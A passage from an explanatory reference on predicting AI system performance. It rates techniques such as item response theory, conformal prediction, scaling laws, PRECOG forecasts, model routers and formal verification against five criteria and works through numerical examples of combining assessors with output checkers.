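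A developer who wants to use such a profile for an agent should measure it on the complete agent, with its tools and instructions, then hold out whole families of tasks to check whether the profile predicts performance on them. Suppose the agent has handled invoices and emails separately, and its next job is to settle disputed invoices by email. Before the agent messages any customers, the developer could run a few dozen trial disputes in a copy of the company's accounts to see whether it combines the two kinds of work as well as the profile predicts.

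## Which existing techniques meet which criteria?

No existing technique meets all five criteria and has clear evidence that its predictions hold in untested regions. Capability models come closest, because they meet all five in their usual form. Assessors can meet all five too, but only if the builder leaves out information about the system's internals and makes the assessor output probabilities.

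The ratings below are this reference's own and apply to the usual form of each technique. They assume every case scores 0 or 1, so a success rate counts as a probability. "Depends" means some versions pass and others fail, or the evidence is mixed. In the last column, "yes" means there is good reason to trust the technique on kinds of case that no test covered, and "no" means the evidence on this is missing or unfavourable.

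| Technique | Anticipative | Standalone | Granular | Behavioural | Distributional | Evidence in untested regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark averages | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self-estimation | Depends | No | Yes | Depends | Yes | No |
| Output checkers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends | Depends |
| Conformal prediction | Depends | Depends | Yes | Depends | No | No |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Depends | Depends | Yes | Depends | No | No |
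| Item response theory | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes | Depends |
| Meta-learning | Yes | Yes | No | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Scaling laws | Yes | Yes | No | No | Depends | Depends |
| Forecasts from task descriptions | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Depends | Yes |
| Model routers | Yes | Depends | Yes | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Human prediction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends | No |
| Formal verification | Yes | Yes | Depends | No | No | Yes |
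| Activation probes | Depends | No | Yes | No | Depends | Depends |
| Capability models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends |
| Assessors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends | Depends | Depends |

### Self-estimates, checkers, probes and assessors

Self-estimation is anticipative and behavioural only when a language model states its confidence. The model can do this before it attempts a task, and a customer needs only a chat window to ask. The probabilities the model computes for its own words don't exist until it has written an answer, and many customers can't see them.

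A trained output checker gives a probability that an answer is right, whereas a simple rule, such as rejecting anything that isn't a real date, only passes or fails it. The rule works equally well on dates from any source, but a trained checker may work less well on new datasets, as the one in *Generalized Correctness Models* did.

Activation probes are only loosely anticipative, because the system must process the prompt before they can make a prediction. Some produce a raw score rather than a probability. On new topics, probes predicted factual recall much better than success on mathematical word problems.

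An assessor fails the behavioural criterion if its inputs include the system's size or architecture, and the distributional criterion if it returns only an expected score. Its performance in untested regions depends mostly on how the builder describes the cases. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, for example, demand ratings worked much better on new benchmarks than word embeddings did. The mix of tests also affects performance. *Beyond the high score* points out that a logistic regression's coefficients would change if the distribution of test instances changed. This happens because the fitted curve is rarely exactly right, so the best fit depends on where most of the tests lie.

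Capability models should also do better than flexible assessors on unfamiliar cases, but the evidence for that advantage is still indirect.

### Item response theory

Item response theory separates the ability of whoever takes a test from the difficulty of each question. If a system has ability a and an instance has difficulty d, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d)))

where k, called the discrimination, sets how steeply the chance of success falls as difficulty rises. When k is 1, this is the formula for the simplest capability model.

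Statisticians estimate the difficulty of an instance, d, from the scores of the systems that attempted it. If they know the systems' abilities and k is 1, the best estimate is the value of d at which the predicted chances of success add up to the number of successes. Suppose four language models with abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 try to convert a date, and two of them succeed. The best estimate of d is 1.5, because the models' chances of success are then 18%, 38%, 62% and 82%, which add up to 2.

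If no model has attempted a date, there are no scores to match, so every value of d fits equally well. A model with ability 1 would have an 88% chance of success if d were −1 and a 12% chance if d were 3. A company could assume that each new date has average difficulty, but it would then get the same forecast for all of them, which fails the granular test. Running the model on the date would provide evidence of the date's difficulty, but the forecast would come too late. Other models could try the date instead, but someone would have to mark their answers, probably by converting the date by hand.

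To avoid this, a builder can train a second predictor to estimate an instance's difficulty from its features. *When AI Difficulty Is Easy* (Martínez-Plumed, Falcón and colleagues, 2022) did this with standard regression models in areas of AI ranging from classification to automated reasoning. *Language Task Difficulty Prediction Through LLM-Annotated Meta-Features* (Moros-Daval, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo) used a language model to annotate the features.

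Suppose such a predictor assigns a difficulty of about −2 to dates with a written month and about 2 to all-number dates that could be read in two ways. For a model with ability 1, the formula gives a 95% chance of success on "7th of June 2001" and a 27% chance on "05/06/01". The forecasts are now granular, but they are reliable on unfamiliar cases only if the learned link between features and difficulty holds there too.

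Difficulty estimates can also help explain whether a system failed because the instance was hard or for some other reason, which Martínez-Plumed and colleagues want to know. For example, the formula gives a system with ability 3 a 98% chance of success on an instance of difficulty −1. If the system fails on that instance, the developer has good reason to look for a cause other than difficulty.

Giving each instance a single difficulty assumes that the same instances are hard for all systems. Of the six imaginary cars described earlier, car A fails on winding roads and car B fails in fog. A winding road in clear weather is hard for A and easy for B, so no single difficulty d fits both. Capability models with several abilities solve this by giving each instance separate demands for bends and fog.

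### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a single guess into a range that will contain the true value at a chosen rate. Suppose an energy company has a model that estimates how much electricity a household uses, and wants a range that is right 90% of the time. The simplest method has three steps:

1. Take 99 households that the developer did not use to train the model, and record how far the model's estimate was from the truth for each one.
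2. Sort these 99 errors by size and find the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 3 units.
3. For a new household, report the model's estimate plus or minus 3 units.

If the new household comes from the same source as the other 99, the range is guaranteed to have at least a 90% chance of containing its true usage. This is because the new household's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all the errors are sorted from smallest to largest. The range contains the true value if that rank is 90 or lower, which happens 90 times in 100. Ties can only raise this figure.

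The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the 100 households would be just as likely to appear in any other order. Independent draws from the same population satisfy this. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, but the range will be wider.

The 90% is an average over all households, and the ranges can be right much less often for some groups. Suppose nine-tenths of households have ordinary heating and the rest have heat pumps. If the ranges are right for 99% of the households with ordinary heating and 9% of those with heat pumps, the overall rate is still 90%. If the company then expands to a town where half the households have heat pumps, the ranges will be right 54% of the time. It could prevent this by calculating a separate range for each type of heating, but only if it knew in advance that heating mattered.

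Conformal prediction is anticipative and standalone when it puts a range around an assessor's prediction of the score, but not when it puts one around the system's own estimate, because that requires running the system. Whether it is behavioural also depends on what it is applied to, since some versions use a classifier's internal probabilities. The usual version is not distributional, because it gives a range at one confidence level and no probabilities within it. When the only possible scores are 0 and 1, the result is often a set that contains both, so the company learns only that the system might succeed or fail.

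### Out-of-distribution detection

An out-of-distribution detector measures how much a new case differs from earlier ones. One common method is to represent each case as a list of numbers, such as an embedding, and measure the distance from the new case to the nearest earlier one. The builder sets a limit, such as the distance that only 5% of ordinary cases exceed, and the detector flags any case beyond it.

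A deployer can compare a case with the instances in its own tests before running the system and without access to the system's internals. Other detectors look for unusual activations or output probabilities, so they need the system to run and often need internal access. These differences explain the three "depends" ratings.

The detector measures how unfamiliar a case is, which isn't always how difficult it is. A language model could easily convert a date with the month in Welsh even if it is far from every tested cell, and "03/04/98" is ambiguous even if hundreds of tested cells are close to it. Distance from the tested cells can't be used as a probability of failure until someone has compared it with results, and no results exist for the most unfamiliar cases.

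A detector can also miss an unfamiliar combination of familiar features. If a developer tested a car on winding roads and in fog, but never both at once, a detector that checks each feature separately will accept a winding road in fog. A detector that checks the features together could flag it.

### Meta-learning and scaling laws

Developers use meta-learning to choose how to train a system for a new dataset. They record how well learning algorithms did on many old datasets and describe each dataset by features such as its size and class balance. For a new dataset, the method recommends the algorithms that did best on similar ones. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou and colleagues contrast this reliance on average past performance with predictions for particular systems and instances.

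Meta-learning is behavioural when used to choose among finished systems with known scores, but not when used to choose training settings that only the developer can control. It is distributional if it estimates a success rate rather than only ranking the options. It is meant to make recommendations for new datasets, but these are likely to be good only if some of the old datasets are similar to the new ones.

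Scaling laws help developers predict the results of training a larger model. Schellaert, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *A Proposal for Scaling the Scaling Laws*, define them as predictable relations between performance and design choices such as the size of the model or dataset. A common form is

L = (C₀ / C)^b

where C is the amount of computation used in training, C₀ and b are constants fitted to smaller models, and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the relationship is a straight line. If b were 0.05, for example, ten times as much computation would reduce the loss by about 11%.

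Buyers usually care more about success on a task than about loss, and success can change much more suddenly. If a task requires ten correct steps in a row, a model that raises the success rate per step from 80% to 95% raises the success rate on the whole task from 11% to 60%. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) says that reasoning abilities often appear reliably only in models with more than 7 billion parameters. Its method predicts the reasoning performance of large models from models with at most 1 billion parameters, by measuring the small models in a way that more closely matches both their original training and the target task.

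Overall benchmark performance is easier to predict. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* covers models of 36 sizes across five orders of magnitude of training computation. Overall performance rose fairly smoothly along an S-shaped curve, and past results were moderately predictable from computation. The evidence that predictions hold in untested regions is therefore reasonably good for the average score of a somewhat larger model, but weaker for abilities that smaller models barely have.

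Scaling laws are not behavioural because they use design details that an outsider often can't observe. Their forecasts can serve as probabilities of success if they predict accuracy rather than loss. The usual laws aren't granular because they don't predict results for single instances, although Zhou and colleagues report increasing interest in versions that do.

### The BIG-bench study

In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) tested how much more they could predict by using records of many models and tasks together. They collected 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a large set of language tasks, covering 51 models in six families and 313 subtasks, with up to five worked examples in the prompt. Each record listed the model's family and number of parameters, the task, the number of examples and the average score.

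The researchers trained several kinds of predictor on these records. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in scores that a predictor explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(prediction − score)² / Σ(mean score − score)²

When the researchers held out records at random, a small neural network predicted them with an R² above 0.95, where 1 is perfect and always predicting the mean scores 0. Its typical error was below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this test was easy because, to predict how a model would do on a task with two worked examples, the network could often use the same model's results on that task with one and three.

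In the hardest test, Ye and colleagues withheld every result for certain model families on certain tasks, and R² fell to 0.86. The training data still included those families' results on other tasks, and other families' results on those tasks. They acknowledge that they mainly tested new combinations of familiar models and tasks. Larger models were harder to predict, which is a problem for using such a method on the next generation of models.

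The researchers also looked at emergent tasks, on which small models do badly and larger ones suddenly improve. With random held-out records, R² was 0.94 for these tasks and 0.95 for the others. In a harder test that withheld all of a model family's results on a task, the network often overestimated scores and sometimes predicted a sudden improvement that didn't happen.

Records from other families improved the predictions. For Gopher, a family with few results, training the predictor on all the families instead of Gopher alone raised R² from 0.74 to 0.87.

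The study also compared ways of choosing which tasks to run on a new model family to predict its results on the rest. BIG-bench Hard, a popular selection of 24 difficult tasks, was a poor choice. Sixteen tasks chosen at random worked about as well, and so did eight tasks found by trying 5,000 random selections. Pacchiardi and colleagues later found that, for single questions, a random reference set was also about as good as a carefully chosen one.

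The models in this study are several generations old, and the method would be harder to apply today because many developers no longer publish parameter counts. The method also predicts averages over whole tasks, so it can't help someone decide which question to give a model.

### PRECOG

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2026) tried to predict benchmark results from a written description alone. For example, before paying anyone to write the questions, someone designing a multiple-choice test might want to know how much scores would fall with 20 options per question instead of 5.

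The researchers built the PRECOG dataset from 2,290 published results. For each result, a language model read the relevant papers and described the task, the data source, the scoring method and how the tested model was prompted. It left out the dataset's name and any results. The researchers converted every score to a 0–100 scale. Of the results, 1,523 came from papers published between January and September 2025, after the forecasting models' training data ended.

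Language models then forecast the scores, and could search earlier papers for similar experiments. These are the average errors on the 2025 results, in points:

- 23.0 for always giving the average score;
- 21.2 for averaging the results with the most similar descriptions;
- 19.6 for Qwen3-32B, an open model;
- 14.6 for GPT-5.

GPT-5's error was about 14.7 points on results from both 2023 and 2024, so its performance probably didn't depend on remembering published scores. The researchers also asked it to forecast results from new papers before search engines had indexed them, to reduce the risk that it was finding the answers online. Its average error on these was 14.0 points. It did about equally well on new and established datasets, which is why this technique has a "yes" in the last column. Mathematics and instruction-following were harder to forecast than multilingual tasks.

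Forecasts with an average error of nearly 15 points can help a researcher avoid a benchmark that is far too easy or far too hard. But a company that needs a success rate of at least 80% would learn little from a forecast of 82%. GPT-5's error fell to 9.9 points on the forecasts in which it had high confidence, so its confidence was informative. Even that error is large for a decision to deploy.

PRECOG is rated "depends" under distributional because only some of its forecasts can be treated as probabilities. A forecast of accuracy can be treated as the probability that the tested model will answer a random question correctly, but this doesn't work for measures such as BLEU, which compares a translation with a reference version. The forecasts aren't granular, since one description covers a whole benchmark.

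### Model routers

A router chooses which of several models should answer each prompt, usually to save money by sending easy prompts to a cheap model. Suppose a correct answer is worth $1, the small model costs 1 cent per prompt and the large one costs 10 cents. If the small model has a 95% chance of success and the large one 97%, their expected values after costs are $0.94 and $0.87, so the router should choose the small model. If the chances are 60% and 90%, the values are $0.59 and $0.80, and it should choose the large one.

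In this example, the large model is the better choice whenever its chance of success is more than 9 percentage points higher than the other model's. A router that overestimated both chances by 10 points would still make the right choice, so a good router isn't necessarily a good predictor of success. Some routers are distributional because they estimate a probability for each model, while others output only a choice.

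Romero-Alvarado and colleagues list routing as one use of assessors, and a router built on an assessor can be standalone and behavioural. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) takes a behavioural approach. Lugoloobi and colleagues' 2026 router greatly reduced costs on a mathematics benchmark, but it relies on activation probes, so it is neither standalone nor behavioural. A router can fail on unfamiliar prompts for the same reasons as the predictor it uses.

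Cascades run a cheap model first and call an expensive one only if an output checker flags the first answer as bad, so they are reactive. They can be sensible when the cheap model costs almost nothing to run and a bad first answer does no harm.

### Human prediction

People can predict whether a system will succeed on each case before it runs, without its help or access to its internals, but they struggle to do so accurately. They can give probabilities if asked, although in ordinary use they usually just decide whether to trust the system.

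The best recent evidence comes from PRECOG, where Park and colleagues asked expert forecasters to predict some of the benchmark results. The experts had an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 13.6 for GPT-5 on the same results. The experts predicted averages, so this doesn't show how well they can predict single failures. The experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux are more relevant to that question. Ordinary participants in those experiments did about as well as if they had always answered "fifty-fifty".

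People seem to be better at judging how hard a task is than at judging whether a system will succeed at it. A company could therefore ask its staff to rate how hard each type of request is, then train an assessor on how those ratings relate to the system's results.

Zhou and colleagues also suggest prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, as a little-explored method for AI. A market could attract people with useful private knowledge but would be too slow and expensive for individual prompts. It would suit a larger question, such as whether a new system will meet its target success rate in its first six months.

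### Formal verification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a certain property for every input in a defined set. For a small example, suppose a program approves a loan when

s = 2x₁ − x₂

is positive, where x₁ and x₂ are measurements that could each be off by up to 0.1. An error in x₁ can change s by at most 0.2, and an error in x₂ can change it by at most 0.1. If s is 0.5 for a particular applicant, it can't be lower than 0.2 for any measurements within those limits, so the decision is the same for all of them. Nobody has to test each possibility.

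Verifiers can extend this reasoning through the layers of a neural network, but the limits usually loosen with each layer, and tightening them takes much more computation. For a large network, the calculated range can easily become too wide to prove anything useful.

Some proofs cover all permitted inputs, while others, like the one for the loan applicant, cover only the region around one case. Only the second kind can distinguish between instances, so the granularity rating is "depends". A proof needs the program or its weights, so it isn't behavioural. It isn't distributional either, because a failed attempt at a proof doesn't give a probability that the system will fail.

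Formal verification has a "yes" for untested regions because a valid proof covers every input in its set, including inputs nobody has tried. But the proof establishes only what the specification states. For example, a date converter proven to always output a real date in the right format could still swap the day and month in "03/04/98". Zhou and colleagues argue that full verification is no longer feasible for many general-purpose systems, partly because nobody can completely specify what those systems should do.

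They also compare their approach with Guaranteed Safe AI, a 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues that requires models of how the system's inputs lead to outputs, how the outputs affect the world and how good the results are. An assessor instead estimates success directly from the input. It is much easier to build, but it gives only an estimate, so a deployer who needs certainty about a particular harm can't rely on it.

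### Which combinations work well together

The most natural combination is an assessor before the run and a checker after it. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a provider uses an assessor to predict from the prompt whether a model's output would break safety policies, and rejects the prompt if so. A content filter could then check the outputs of the remaining prompts.

The earlier example of a company with 1,000 customer requests gives an idea of the benefit. An assessor gave 400 requests a 95% chance of success, 300 a 70% chance and 300 a 20% chance. A correct answer gains 1, an error loses 4, and passing a request to staff counts as 0. Suppose the company adds a checker that catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 5% of right ones, and staff handle everything it rejects. A request with a chance of success p is then worth

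0.95p − 0.2 × 4 × (1 − p)

If running costs are negligible, the results are as follows:

| Method | Requests the system attempts | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor only | 400 | 300 |
| Checker only | 1,000 | 337.5 |
| Both | 700 | 472.5 |

With the checker in place, the system can attempt any request whose chance of success is above about 46%, instead of 80%. The assessor still helps because the system would make so many errors on the hardest 300 requests that the checker would miss too many.

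This calculation assumes that the checker catches the same share of errors in every group. If the checker is a language model with weaknesses similar to the system's, it may miss a larger share of errors on hard requests. If it caught only 40% of errors in the middle group, the company would lose about 17 by letting the system attempt those requests. The company should therefore measure the checker's performance separately for each level of predicted success.

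An out-of-distribution detector can help with an assessor's main weakness, its performance on unfamiliar cases. The company could use the assessor's probability when a request resembles the tested ones and send the others to staff. It could then add the system's scores on a sample of those unfamiliar requests to the assessor's training data. A detector would also be useful alongside conformal prediction, because a sudden increase in flagged cases suggests that the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

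Formal verification works best alongside an assessor when one kind of failure is much worse than the rest and easy to define. If an agent handles refunds, a developer could put ordinary payment software between the agent and the bank, and prove that this software never refunds more than the purchase price. The proof doesn't depend on how the language model behaves. The assessor can then estimate whether the agent will give each customer the right refund, where a mistake costs at most the purchase price.
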